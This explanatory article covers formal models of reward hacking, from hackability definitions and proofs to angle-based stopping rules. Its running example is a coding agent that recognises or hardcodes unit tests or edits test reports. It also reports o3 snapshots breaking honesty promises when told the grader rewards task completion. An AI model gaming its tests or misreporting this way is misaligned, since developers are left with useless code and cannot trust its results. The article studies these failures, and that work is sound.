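# How researchers build formal models of reward gaming and specification failure

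## What a model of reward gaming describes and where one can start

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards whatever earned more of it. Reward gaming, which most papers call reward hacking, occurs when the system raises that reward in a way that fails the purpose behind it. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) recalls two examples. A boat in a racing game spun in circles collecting bonus items instead of following the track, and a robot fooled the system scoring it by placing itself between the camera and the object it was meant to grasp. A formal model of reward gaming specifies mathematically what the system can do, what training rewards, what the designers wanted, and often how training changes the system's behaviour.

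The economist Charles Goodhart made the underlying observation, now known as Goodhart's law, in 1975, before the field existed. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) repeats the usual wording, that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure.

### A coding agent and its unit tests

Suppose a company trains a coding agent on small programming tasks. The agent reads a description, writes a function and submits it. Unit tests, which are short programs, then call the function on chosen inputs and compare the results with stored answers. The agent earns 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. It can earn the 1 by solving the task, or by writing code that recognises the test inputs and returns the stored answers. Such code is useless to anyone who calls the function on a different input. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*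 includes hardcoding test cases among the things current AIs routinely do to score well.

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process. A state is everything that affects what happens next, such as the task description, the files and any test output so far. An action is something the agent can do in that state, such as submitting a particular piece of code. The policy gives the probability that the agent takes each action in a given state, and the environment determines which state follows. A reward function $R(s,a)$ assigns a number to taking action $a$ in state $s$. The return is the expected sum of rewards over a whole attempt, with the reward at step $t$ multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1.

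Models of reward gaming need two reward functions for the same agent. The proxy reward is the one used in training, here the 1 or 0 from the tests. The true reward measures what the company wants, which is code that works on every input. Nobody can compute the true reward in general, but the modeller still gives it a symbol because the model has to describe how the two rewards differ.

Visit counts make the comparison easy. Write $F^{\pi}(s,a)$ for the number of times policy $\pi$ can expect to reach state $s$ and take action $a$ there, with later visits discounted. Then, as Skalse and colleagues set it out, the return is

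$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,F^{\pi}(s,a).$$

Each state-action pair contributes what it pays times how often the policy gets there. The same counts serve for both rewards. (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, multiply the counts by $1-\gamma$ so that they sum to one and form a probability distribution; they use the name occupancy measure.)

In an invented example, an honest attempt is correct 60% of the time and passes exactly when it is correct. The agent may submit once more after a failure, and $\gamma$ is 0.9.

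| Policy | Visit counts that can earn reward | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try to solve; stop if the tests fail | (task, solve): 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Try to solve; if the tests fail, recognise them | (task, solve): 1; (failed, recognise): 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| Recognise the tests at once | (task, recognise): 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The policy that never solves anything has the highest proxy return, but that ranking depends on the discount. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models, reports that nearly all such training sets $\gamma$ to 1. When $\gamma$ is 1, the last two policies have the same proxy return, although one of them delivers a working function in six out of ten tasks. Lambert adds that discounting may matter again as agents take real sequences of steps, such as running code and calling tools.

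Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that designers choose such a proxy by picturing a typical range of behaviour and picking a reward that captures their aim within it. Average vehicle speed is a reasonable proxy for smooth traffic when people drive as they usually do. Similarly, when programmers are trying to solve the task, their code mostly passes if it is right and fails if it is wrong. Training then changes the visit counts, and can put most of the weight on actions that almost never occurred when the designers judged the proxy.

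### How training uses the reward

Coding agents are language models, which produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A modeller can treat each token as an action, or treat a whole answer as a single action with a single reward, which Lambert calls the bandit view. The bandit view is simpler and fits much of current training, but it can't represent an agent that submits code, reads the failure message and only then cheats.

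When no program can check an answer, developers train the language model using a reward model, a network that predicts how good an output is. People, or another AI system, compare two outputs for the same prompt, and training adjusts the network until the preferred output tends to score higher. The standard Bradley-Terry assumption is that a judge prefers output $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability $\sigma(r(y_1)-r(y_2))$, where $r$ is the output's score and $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Developers then train the language model to raise its score from this network. InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that established this approach, used about 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning, according to Lambert. The proxy here is an estimate of the judge's opinion, and Wang and colleagues note that such an estimate too easily picks up features like an authoritative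 tone and neat formatting.

A verifier marks an output as passing or failing by a fixed procedure; *Sparsity Curse* (2026) lists answer checkers, rule-based evaluators and executable tests. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a Chinese reasoning model trained largely this way, counts a reliable verifier among the essentials, next to hard questions and enough computing power. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, the first version of that model learned only from rules that checked its answers (by matching them or by running code) and their format. The update rule was group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) had introduced. For each task the policy produces a group of rollouts, or complete attempts; DeepSeekMath used 64. Each rollout $i$ receives an advantage,

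$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)},$$

and training makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Take a group of eight in which two rollouts solve the task, one recognises the tests and five fail. The three that pass each get an advantage of about +1.29, the failures about −0.77. The cheat receives exactly the same push as the solutions. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero, and *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) notes that such a group adds nothing to the update, however many of its answers were wrong. So on a task that is too hard for the agent, a single rollout that recognises the tests is the only success in its group, and its advantage rises to about +2.65.

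Both kinds of training commonly subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, the model as it stood before optimisation:

$$\mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

The KL divergence averages, over the trained policy's outputs, the logarithm of how much more probable each output has become. If the reference policy detects the tests in one rollout in a thousand and the trained policy does so every time, the divergence is about 6.9 (the natural logarithm of 1,000), provided nothing else about its writing changes. If the reference policy passes 60% of the time, the switch raises the proxy reward by 0.4 and adds a penalty of $6.9\beta$. The penalty outweighs the gain at $\beta = 0.1$ but is much smaller than the gain at $\beta = 0.01$. The penalty applies to any change from the reference policy, so switching to an honest solution that the reference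 policy finds once in a thousand rollouts adds the same $6.9\beta$. Values of $\beta$ are not always directly comparable between papers, because some methods subtract the penalty from the reward at each token, while GRPO, as DeepSeekMath explains, adds it to the training loss separately.

### Specification failure, gaming, tampering and reward-seeking

Specification failure is a mismatch between the two rewards. Wang and colleagues say it occurs whenever the proxy fails to preserve the true reward's ranking of outputs. The unit tests give a real solution and a list of stored answers the same reward of 1, so the failure exists before the agent writes any code, and it may stay harmless if no agent exploits it. Reward gaming also requires a policy that exploits the failure. Definitions differ on how far the true reward must fall, and compared with what, to count as gaming.

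Tampering is gaming the reward by changing the process that produces it. An agent that edits the test report to record a pass is tampering, but one that games the tests by recognising their inputs is not, because it leaves the tests unchanged. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes coding environments that researchers deliberately left open to shortcuts of this sort. Some earlier work reserves "reward gaming" for cases without tampering. Skalse and colleagues reasonably consider this distinction imprecise. If the state includes the test files and the report, a reward function can in principle penalise editing them like any other action. If the modeller leaves them out of the state, the model cannot represent the edit.

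Reward-seeking concerns how the agent arrives at its behaviour. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026), a December post by a researcher at the evaluation group Apollo Research, defines it as actively reasoning about what would lead to high reward and acting accordingly. The post gives four cases to distinguish it from gaming. The spinning boat games its reward without seeking it, since it has no concept of reward. A model seeks reward without gaming it if it sees that it could hardcode the unit tests but solves the task properly because it thinks a grader would probably catch the hardcoding. A model that hardcodes the tests because it concludes that this would score higher is doing both. A model that solves the task without considering the score is doing neither.

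A well-behaved reward-seeker can have the same visit counts in training as a model that never thinks about scores, in which case a formal model built only from rewards and visit counts cannot distinguish them. To separate them, researchers have to change what the agent believes. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a paper Meinke supervised, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took snapshots from one training run of OpenAI's o3, without safety training, and trained copies on invented documents that gave opposite accounts of what the grader rewards. A late snapshot broke an explicit promise of honesty 87% of the time when the documents said the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they said it rewards honesty. For an earlier snapshot, the figures were 40% and 24%. These results come from a single run of one model family, but the gap is hard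 to explain if the late model ignored its grader. Their definition of reward-seeking also allows for degrees and does not require the reasoning to appear in the model's written thoughts, which makes it easier to build into equations than Meinke's.

### What a model adds to a list of incidents

Researchers have collected many cases of reward gaming, which show that it happens in very different systems. But these cases don't help much in predicting whether the next training run will produce gaming, or whether doubling the number of tests would help. To build a formal model, researchers have to state their assumptions, so readers can see where the model might be wrong. They can then derive consequences from those assumptions, including some that nobody had guessed. Some of these consequences are predictions that an experiment can contradict.

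*Physics of RL*, a post about when training produces reward-seeking, illustrates all of this on a small scale. Its model classifies every rollout as reward-seeking or not, lets each kind improve with practice, and lets practice in one training environment carry over to others. The post calls some of its assumptions unrealistic, such as the assumption that getting better at a task without thinking about reward doesn't help rollouts that do think about it. If reward-seeking starts with an advantage in skill and carries over well, the model implies that the more varied the training is, the rarer reward-seeking can be at the start and still take over. The post then proposes a test on small language models in which researchers can measure, and perhaps set, the skill advantage and the carry-over. If carry-over turned out to be weaker for reward-seeking than for ordinary task skills, the argument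 for the prediction would no longer hold, and researchers would know which assumption was wrong, which they couldn't learn from an anecdote about a cheating agent.

### Three starting points

A modeller can start from known components, writing down the parts of the training setup as they are (the states, the actions, the tests, who can write to which file) and working out what follows. Skalse and colleagues work this way. They assume nothing about the path that optimisation takes and ask only whether there are two policies that the proxy and the true reward rank in opposite orders. An earlier framework they discuss, the corrupt reward Markov decision process of Everitt and colleagues (2017), adds one component, a distinction between corrupted and uncorrupted reward. Conclusions reached this way hold for any learning algorithm, but they show what could happen and rarely how likely it is.

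Researchers can also assume a mechanism and derive its consequences. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), whose result Skalse and colleagues summarise, assumed that the proxy covers only some of the features that matter, that each feature brings diminishing benefit, and that each further improvement in one feature does more harm to the rest. Under those conditions, optimising the proxy can drive the true reward arbitrarily low. For the coding agent, the missing features might be readability and security, which unit tests seldom check. Assuming a mechanism gives sharp predictions from a few lines of algebra, but a different mechanism may be at work in the real system.

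The remaining option is to start from observed behaviour by training agents, recording both the proxy and true rewards, and fitting equations to the data. Pan and colleagues (2022) built proxies by hand for several environments and found gaming in five of nine settings. In some runs both rewards rose at first, then the true reward collapsed while the proxy kept rising. With the coding agent, researchers could plot the pass rate on the training tests against the pass rate on tests not used in training. Fitting gives numerical estimates from existing systems, but it needs some stand-in for the true reward and gives little assurance that the equations hold outside the range of the data.

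Where to start depends on the decision the model has to inform. An engineer deciding whether the agent may write to the test directory can learn a good deal from the components alone, before any training. The engineer needs measured curves, or a mechanism that someone has already checked against them, to decide how long to let a run continue.

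## Choosing a definition of reward gaming

The strictest definition of reward gaming in common use compares every policy with every other and counts any fall in the true reward, however small. Skalse and colleagues call two reward functions hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

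Take $J_1$ as the expected return under the proxy and $J_2$ as the expected return under the true reward. Switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ then raises the proxy and lowers what the designers wanted. If the set contains no such pair, the two rewards are unhackable. (The conference version of the paper has the title *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*.)

The coding agent's unit tests are hackable because switching from solving the task to recognising the tests raises the proxy return and lowers the true return to zero.

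Skalse and colleagues leave the path training takes out of their definition because nobody can reliably predict which policies deep reinforcement learning will find. They cite a simulated running robot that learned to cartwheel and scored so far above earlier results that it broke the simulator. In a later post, *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, Skalse adds that the definition also ensures that an unhackable proxy can never give the agent an incentive to reduce the true reward, which is what one would want "unhackable" to mean.

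Ties don't count as disagreement, so two kinds of proxy pass easily. An equivalent proxy ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does. A trivial proxy gives every policy the same return, so an agent can't learn anything from it. Designers would like something in between, a simpler proxy that ties some policies the true reward ranks differently but never reverses their order. Ordinary functions can be related in this way. For example, the function that replaces every negative number with zero and leaves the rest unchanged makes many numbers equal but never reverses the order of any two.

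Skalse and colleagues look for such a proxy with a cleaning robot that can clean any combination of three rooms, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that assigns 1 each to the attic and bedroom and 0 to the kitchen is unhackable as long as the robot just picks a set of rooms. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen. Leaving out a room is therefore sometimes safe here, but not once the robot can act at random.

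### Why expected return is linear in visit counts

At step $t$, the expected reward is the sum, over all state-action pairs, of the probability of that pair times its reward. Since $R(s,a)$ does not depend on $t$, it can move outside the discounted sum over time:

$$J(\pi)=\sum_t \gamma^t \sum_{s,a} P(s_t=s,\,a_t=a)\,R(s,a)=\sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\sum_t \gamma^t P(s_t=s,\,a_t=a).$$

The last sum is the visit count $F^\pi(s,a)$, so a policy's return is the sum of its visit counts, with the rewards as fixed weights. If one policy's visit counts are 30% of a second policy's plus 70% of a third's, its return is 30% of the second's return plus 70% of the third's, whatever the reward function. The same holds for mixtures in any other proportions.

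This is enough to spoil a proxy that ranks every action correctly. Suppose the agent acts once and chooses between A, B and C.

| Policy | True return | Proxy return |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | 1 | 1 |
| Always B | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Always C | 0 | 0 |
| 30% A, 70% C | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Both rewards rank A above B and B above C. The pair is still hackable, because moving from always choosing B to the mixture raises the proxy reward from 0.1 to 0.3 and lowers the true reward from 0.5 to 0.3.

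In the coding case, A could be a complete solution, B a function that works except on rare inputs, and C code that doesn't run. The company values B half as much as A, but its grader gives B only a tenth of the marks. An agent that cannot yet write complete solutions reliably then earns more marks on average by attempting an ambitious rewrite that works three times in ten than by submitting B every time. The company gets less value as a result, even though nobody has cheated and the grader has ranked every submission correctly.

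Any mixture with a share of A between 10% and 50% gives the same kind of reversal, because it scores higher than B on the proxy and lower on the true reward. The reversals disappear only if the grader's mark for B is exactly 0.5.

### The general result

The example generalizes to a proof for agents that can flip a coin at the start of an attempt and remember the result. Suppose two rewards are unhackable and neither is trivial. Then some policy must be best under both rewards, and some policy must be worst under both. Mixtures of these two policies cover every return in between. Any other policy therefore has the same true return as a mixture with share $\alpha$ of the best policy, and the same proxy return as a mixture with share $\beta$. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ, the mixture halfway between them is better than the policy under one reward and worse under the other. For action B, the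 shares are 0.5 and 0.1, and the halfway point is the 30% in the table. Unhackability therefore requires $\alpha=\beta$ for every policy, so the two rewards rank all policies identically.

The standard setting allows only stationary policies, whose action probabilities depend only on the current state. This makes policies harder to mix. In a hallway, an agent that flips a coin once to pick a direction and keeps walking reaches one end, while an agent that flips a coin at every step wanders around the middle. Skalse and colleagues avoid this problem by working with visit counts. Their theorem applies to any policy set that contains an open set, meaning at least one policy together with every policy whose action probabilities are close enough to its own.

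Each policy in an open set takes every action with some positive probability, so dividing the visit count for each action in a state by the state's total recovers the policy. Different policies in the set therefore have different visit counts. A standard theorem of topology then implies that any small enough change to a policy's visit counts, in any feasible direction, gives the visit counts of another policy in the set.

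Because returns are weighted sums, all points with the same proxy return as a given point in that region form a flat surface through it, with higher returns on one side and lower returns on the other. The true reward has its own flat surface through the same point. If the two surfaces cross at an angle, the proxy return is higher and the true return lower in a wedge between them. The region contains every point close enough to the given one, so some policy lies in that wedge and the pair is hackable. The two surfaces must therefore coincide for an unhackable pair.

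This result extends from one small region to the whole policy set. If two policies have equal true returns, the difference between their visit counts, scaled down far enough, fits inside the region and lies along the true reward's flat surface. It therefore lies along the proxy's surface too, so by linearity the two policies also have equal proxy returns. The same argument works with the rewards swapped, so both rewards have the same ties. An unhackable pair also has no reversals, so the two rankings are the same.

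In symbols, $J_{\text{proxy}} = a\,J_{\text{true}} + b$, where $a > 0$. The reward functions can still differ. For example, a designer can give the agent a bonus for entering a state and take it back, suitably discounted, when the agent leaves, which changes every policy's return by the same amount.

The theorem can still apply when we ignore policies that training would never produce. Skalse and colleagues show that it holds for the set of all policies within some margin of the best return, and for the set of all nearly deterministic policies. Skalse's post adds the set of policies close to a given base policy. So a KL penalty that keeps a model near its reference policy may well limit the damage, but it does not make an imperfect proxy unhackable. The cleaning robot's safe proxy also becomes hackable once the robot may randomise. Cleaning the attic half the time scores higher than always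 cleaning the kitchen on the proxy (0.5 against 0), but lower on the true reward (0.5 against 1).

### Finite policy sets and the 2026 correction

The theorem does not apply to a finite set of policies, because it relies on making small changes to a policy. If the agent in the table can only always play A, always play B or always play C, a proxy that gives A, B and C rewards of 1, 0 and 0 is unhackable. It ranks B and C as equal but does not reverse the true reward's ranking of any two policies, and it is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward.

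Skalse and colleagues stated that such a proxy exists for any true reward and any finite policy set, provided at least two of the policies have different visit counts. Their proof gradually changes the true reward $R$ into $-R$, which reverses every strict ranking. Just before the first reversal, two policies must tie, and the reward function at that point is the required proxy. This works only if the path from $R$ to $-R$ avoids trivial reward functions, since otherwise all the policies might tie at once. They argued that the trivial functions occupy so few dimensions that a path can avoid them.

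*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (Edinburgh and Stanford, May 2026) found a case in which they do block it. Suppose the set contains only two policies, such as solving the task and recognising the tests. If a reward function ranks them in the same order as the true reward, it is equivalent. If it ranks them in the opposite order, the pair is hackable, and if it ties them, it is trivial. These are the only possibilities, so the promised proxy, which would be neither equivalent, hackable nor trivial, does not exist.

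The slip lies in the count of dimensions. For two policies to tie, their returns have to be equal, and that is a single equation,

$$\sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,\bigl(F^{\pi_1}(s,a)-F^{\pi_0}(s,a)\bigr)=0.$$

A single equation removes one dimension, not the two counted in the original proof. The trivial functions then separate $R$ from $-R$, so every path between them passes through a trivial function. The same thing happens in larger sets if all the visit counts lie on one line, as they do for always A, always C and an even mixture of the two. The sign of one number then determines the whole ranking. The corrected theorem requires visit counts that do not all lie on one line. The trivial functions must then satisfy at least two independent equations, so a path from $R$ to $-R$ can avoid them.

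The 2026 paper calls this a minor oversight, and the result for open sets is unaffected. But the two-policy case also contradicts the original paper's corollary that any set of two or more policies without ties allows a non-trivial simplification (a proxy that keeps all ties, merges some distinctions and reverses none). With two policies there is only one distinction, and merging it makes the proxy constant, which is trivial.

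Skalse writes in the post that the finite result is unlikely to be very useful in practice, because the proxy it provides is essentially a slightly perturbed copy of the true reward. Language models also sample their outputs, so a set of deterministic policies describes them poorly. The finite setting fits better when a company has already trained five versions of its agent and uses the unit tests only to choose one. There are ten pairs to compare, and the tests might not reverse the true reward's ranking of any of them. But the theorem only shows that some unhackable proxy exists for those five versions, which is no reason to think that the company's tests are one.

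### Errors in a learned model of the world

Training can go wrong even with a correct reward if the agent learns in a faulty simulation. One kind of simulation is a world model, a learned predictor of the state that will follow each action. Suppose the company saves time by training its coding agent in a world model that predicts what each command would do, and the model wrongly predicts that a broken command succeeds. The agent can learn to rely on that command, and it will then fail on a real machine.

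*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines this failure by swapping the roles in the definition of hackability. It keeps one reward function and compares two transition models, $T$ for the real environment and $T'$ for the learned one. They are exploitable if there are policies with

$$J_T(\pi) > J_T(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{T'}(\pi') > J_{T'}(\pi).$$

The flat-surface proof relies on both returns being weighted sums of the same visit counts, which holds when two reward functions share one environment. It doesn't carry over to two transition models, because the same policy then has two different sets of visit counts, and the return is not linear in the transition probabilities. The paper instead works directly with action probabilities. For finite states and actions, a policy's return is a ratio of two polynomials in those probabilities, so it has a well-defined direction of steepest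 increase wherever every action has positive probability. If the steepest directions for the two returns differ anywhere in an open set, some small change of policy raises one return and lowers the other. If they agree throughout the open set, they agree for all policies because the returns are ratios of polynomials, and the two rankings are identical.

On any policy set containing an open set, every pair of transition models is exploitable unless the two are equivalent or one is trivial. The argument does not depend on why the two returns disagree, so the theorem of Skalse and colleagues follows as a special case.

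The finite-set guarantee has no such counterpart. The paper's counterexample has two states, an even chance of starting in either, and a reward of 1 for the right action in each state ($a_0$ in $s_0$, $a_1$ in $s_1$). One policy always takes the right action and earns the maximum under any transition model. Another always takes the wrong action and earns nothing. A third always plays $a_0$, which is right only in $s_0$. It starts in each state half the time, so its return is strictly between the other two, and the three policies rank in the same order under every transition model. The visit counts are not on one line, so the corrected condition holds, but no non-equivalent pair of models exists.

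This failure is harmless, since even a very inaccurate world model would rank these policies correctly, but it shows that the condition for rewards is not sufficient for transition models. Reward functions can take any values, so a path can always run from $R$ to $-R$. A transition model has no negative, because transition probabilities must be non-negative and sum to one. The paper leaves open which tasks and finite policy sets allow an imperfect but unexploitable model.

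It gets further with a weaker definition, which counts a reversal only if both returns change by more than $\varepsilon$. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let $\delta$ be the largest gap, over all states and actions, between the probabilities that the two models give to any set of next states. Then no reversal of that size is possible as long as

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} \le \frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

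The left side is roughly the number of future steps that matter. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.001$, the right side is about 10.6 steps. Planning over 100 steps with the same tolerance would require the model's error to be about a hundred times smaller. The bound is tight, meaning some environments reach it, but it gives no guarantee when $\gamma$ is 1, the usual setting for language models.

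### What a strict definition is good for

Laidlaw and colleagues call the requirement for unhackability "clearly too restrictive", and complain that it does not help to say what makes a proxy good. In the A, B and C example, a grader that gives B 0.1 is hackable, and so is a grader that gives B 0.49. So is one that pays for the exact opposite of what the company wants. A yes-or-no label that nearly every proxy shares cannot rank them, and ranking is what a company needs when it chooses between two test suites. (Their own definition asks instead whether a proxy that correlates with the true reward on a reference policy's behaviour leads, once optimised, to a worse true return than that policy's; *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes it as less strict.)

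Calling a proxy hackable also doesn't indicate how bad the result is. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) point out in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* that a proxy can be hackable whether the policy that training produces is beneficial or harmful. For example, an agent that completely optimises the grader that gives B 0.1 always plays A, which is also best for the company. Marklund and colleagues propose comparing the agent's true return with the return if nobody deploys an agent, and counting the agent as harmful if its return is lower. To measure how harmful it is, they add a lower reference point, the value of a course of events that has nothing to do with human preferences. A coding agent whose functions fail on rare inputs may still be well above the first reference point, while one that wipes the company's repositories is far below it, and both could come from hackable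 proxies.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is symmetric, so a proxy for washing dishes counts as hackable because some policy would solve climate change and leave the dishes dirty, even though no dishwashing robot will find that policy. They worry more about simple behaviours with a low proxy return and a high true return, since an agent may pass through these early in training and lead its designers to trust the proxy wrongly. They also say that a hackable proxy is far from guaranteed to be hacked.

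One defence of the definition is that the theorem shows what an argument for a proxy's safety has to add. The theorem applies to sets of policies with room for small changes, and it counts every reversal between two policies, however slight or unlikely. Anyone who claims that an imperfect proxy is safe to optimise has to drop one of these conditions and justify doing so. They can restrict the policies to a set without that room, ignore losses below some size, or argue that training will not reach the bad pairs. It is not enough to show that the agent scores close to the maximum or stays close to the reference policy, because both conditions leave an open set of policies. Either argument also needs an assumption about where the proxy is wrong and by how much. Skalse and colleagues draw the cautious conclusion that developers should use learned rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting,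 then validate the policy before deploying it.

This defence is sound, but it gives the definition a narrower use than its name suggests. Modellers can use it to check whether a safety argument is complete, but to choose between graders they have to drop one of its conditions. Skalse and colleagues suggest counting only reversals in which the true return falls by more than some margin. This is enough to separate the graders in the A, B and C example. With a mark of 0.1 for B, a change of policy that raises the proxy can lower the true return by up to 0.4. With a mark of 0.49 it can lower it by at most 0.01, and with the reversed reward by the full 1. The calculation is easy because the table lists the true value of every action. For real code nobody has those values, so a modeller has to make an assumption about the proxy's errors instead.

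## Bounding the harm of a partly correct proxy

We can compare the three graders in the A, B and C example by treating each reward function as an arrow and measuring the angle between the proxy and the true reward. The angle is about 0.7 degrees for the grader that gives B 0.49, 25 degrees for the one that gives B 0.1, and 180 degrees for the one that reverses the true reward. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) uses this angle to work out when further training on a proxy can start to do harm.

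Computing the angle starts with removing the part of each reward that no policy can affect. When the agent makes a single choice, that means subtracting the average, because raising all the marks equally doesn't change any ranking. The true values 1, 0.5 and 0 become 0.5, 0 and −0.5, and the marks 1, 0.1 and 0 become 0.63, −0.27 and −0.37. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results gives 0.5. Dividing that by the product of the two arrows' lengths (0.707 and 0.779) gives a cosine of 0.908, so the angle is 25 degrees.

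Two rewards at an angle of zero rank all policies identically. *STARC* (2023) defines a family of distances that includes this angle. For every distance in the family, a small value is both necessary and sufficient for low worst-case regret, where regret is the true return lost by relying on the proxy. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) adds that almost all reward functions are nearly at right angles to any given one, so even a proxy at 60 degrees carries a lot of information about the true reward.

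### Why the true reward rises and then falls

The visit counts of all possible policies form a polytope, a solid with flat faces, and each corner is a deterministic policy. If the coding agent can submit an honest solution that works 90% of the time, code that recognises the tests, or code that doesn't run, the polytope is a triangle. The honest solution has a proxy return and a true return of 0.9, the code that recognises the tests has a proxy return of 1 and a true return of 0, and the code that doesn't run has 0 for both. The angle between the proxy and true rewards is 65 degrees.

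An untrained agent that does each of these a third of the time has a true return of 0.30. Training that raises the proxy as fast as possible moves the agent straight along the proxy's arrow, away from broken code and towards both kinds of code that pass. The true return must also rise, because the angle is below 90 degrees. It reaches 0.43 when the agent has stopped submitting broken code, with 47% of its submissions honest and 53% relying on recognising the tests. The path has then reached an edge of the triangle, where the agent can raise the proxy further only by replacing honest solutions with test recognition. As it does so, the true return falls to zero.

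In larger environments the path hits the boundary many times, and each time it changes direction, which may reduce the true return. Each new stretch gains less proxy reward per unit of distance than the one before, which is why Karwowski and colleagues expect harm to become more likely as optimisation continues. A small angle makes harm less likely. For example, with the grader that gives B 0.1, the path hits an edge and follows it to A, and the true return rises all the way. The argument assumes that training roughly follows the steepest path. Karwowski and colleagues expect this of most algorithms because those algorithms also follow gradients.

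To see how often the true return rises and then falls, the researchers generated small environments: grids, grids with a cliff, trees, and random environments with up to 512 states. In each, they drew two random reward functions, took one as the true reward, and mixed the other into it in increasing proportions to make ten proxies. They then optimised each proxy with increasing pressure, starting from nearly random behaviour. The true return ended below its earlier peak in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. That figure includes even small drops and depends on the mix of environments and rewards they chose, so it doesn't estimate the rate for language models. But the result shows that the pattern can occur without a clever agent or a setup designed to produce it.

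### A stopping rule and what it costs

The geometry also gives a rule for when to stop. Suppose the modeller is confident that the true reward lies within an angle $\theta$ of the proxy, and that the next training step makes an angle $\varphi$ with the proxy. In the worst case the true reward lies on the far side of the proxy, at an angle of $\varphi+\theta$ from the step. The step can therefore reduce the true return once $\varphi+\theta$ exceeds 90 degrees, or equivalently once $\cos\varphi<\sin\theta$. In terms of things one can measure, training should stop at the first policy $\pi_i$ for which

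$$\frac{J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi_{i+1})-J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi_i)}{\lVert F^{\pi_{i+1}}-F^{\pi_i}\rVert}<\sin(\theta)\,\lVert MR_{\text{proxy}}\rVert .$$

The left side is the gain in proxy return per unit of change in the visit counts. $MR_{\text{proxy}}$ is the proxy without the part that no policy can affect, and the double bars denote length.

In the triangle, the proxy's length is 0.78. Along the edge the agent gains only 0.07 per unit of distance, well below the threshold of 0.71 for an angle of 65 degrees, so the rule stops training at the edge and keeps the true return at 0.43. Any assumed angle between about 5 and 90 degrees gives the same stopping point, so a rough guess would do here. The rule picks the best point on the path that training happens to take, but every point on this path is poor. An agent that always tried honestly would earn 0.90, and the agent the company is left with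 recognises the tests more than half the time.

In the experiments, the rule prevented every drop but gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the environment. It loses this reward because it stops as soon as any reward within the angle could fall, even though most of the others would still rise. The loss was smaller when the angle was small. If $\theta$ is set too low, the guarantee no longer holds, and the result can be as bad as training without the rule.

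Karwowski and colleagues also find the policy with the best worst case among all policies, not only those on the path. It maximises the proxy return minus a penalty, weighted in proportion to $\tan\theta$, on the part of the visit counts perpendicular to the proxy. This method still needs the same assumption about the angle.

### Correlation under the reference policy

The angle compares two rewards across everything the agent could do, but designers rarely know the true reward that broadly. Laidlaw and colleagues require only that the proxy and the true reward correlate positively over the states and actions the reference policy visits. They count the proxy as gamed when optimizing it yields a lower true return than the reference policy's.

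This threshold is easy to apply, but it depends on how good the reference policy is. If the reference policy solves 30% of tasks, and the trained agent solves 50% and recognises the tests in another 40%, the agent is not gaming its reward under this definition.

Their main result limits how far the true return can fall. For any policy $\pi$ that stays within the situations and actions the reference policy sometimes visits,

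$$\frac{J(\pi,R)-J(\pi_{\text{ref}},R)}{\sigma_R}\;\ge\;\frac1r\left(\frac{J(\pi,\tilde R)-J(\pi_{\text{ref}},\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

Here $R$ is the true reward, $\tilde R$ the proxy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference policy. $J$ is the return, computed from visit counts scaled to sum to one. Over the reference policy's visits, the two rewards have standard deviations $\sigma_R$ and $\sigma_{\tilde R}$ and correlation $r$, and $r$ must be positive. The chi-squared divergence $\chi^2$ measures how far the new policy's visit counts differ from the reference policy's. It is the average, over the new policy's visits, of the ratio of the new policy's scaled count for each state-action pair to the reference policy's, minus 1.

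The proof starts by rescaling both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy, then subtracting $r$ times the true reward from the proxy. The remainder is the part of the proxy that is uncorrelated with the true reward, and its variance is $1-r^2$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving the visit counts by $\chi^2$ can raise the average of this remainder by at most $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$. Any gain in the proxy beyond that amount must come from an increase in the true reward.

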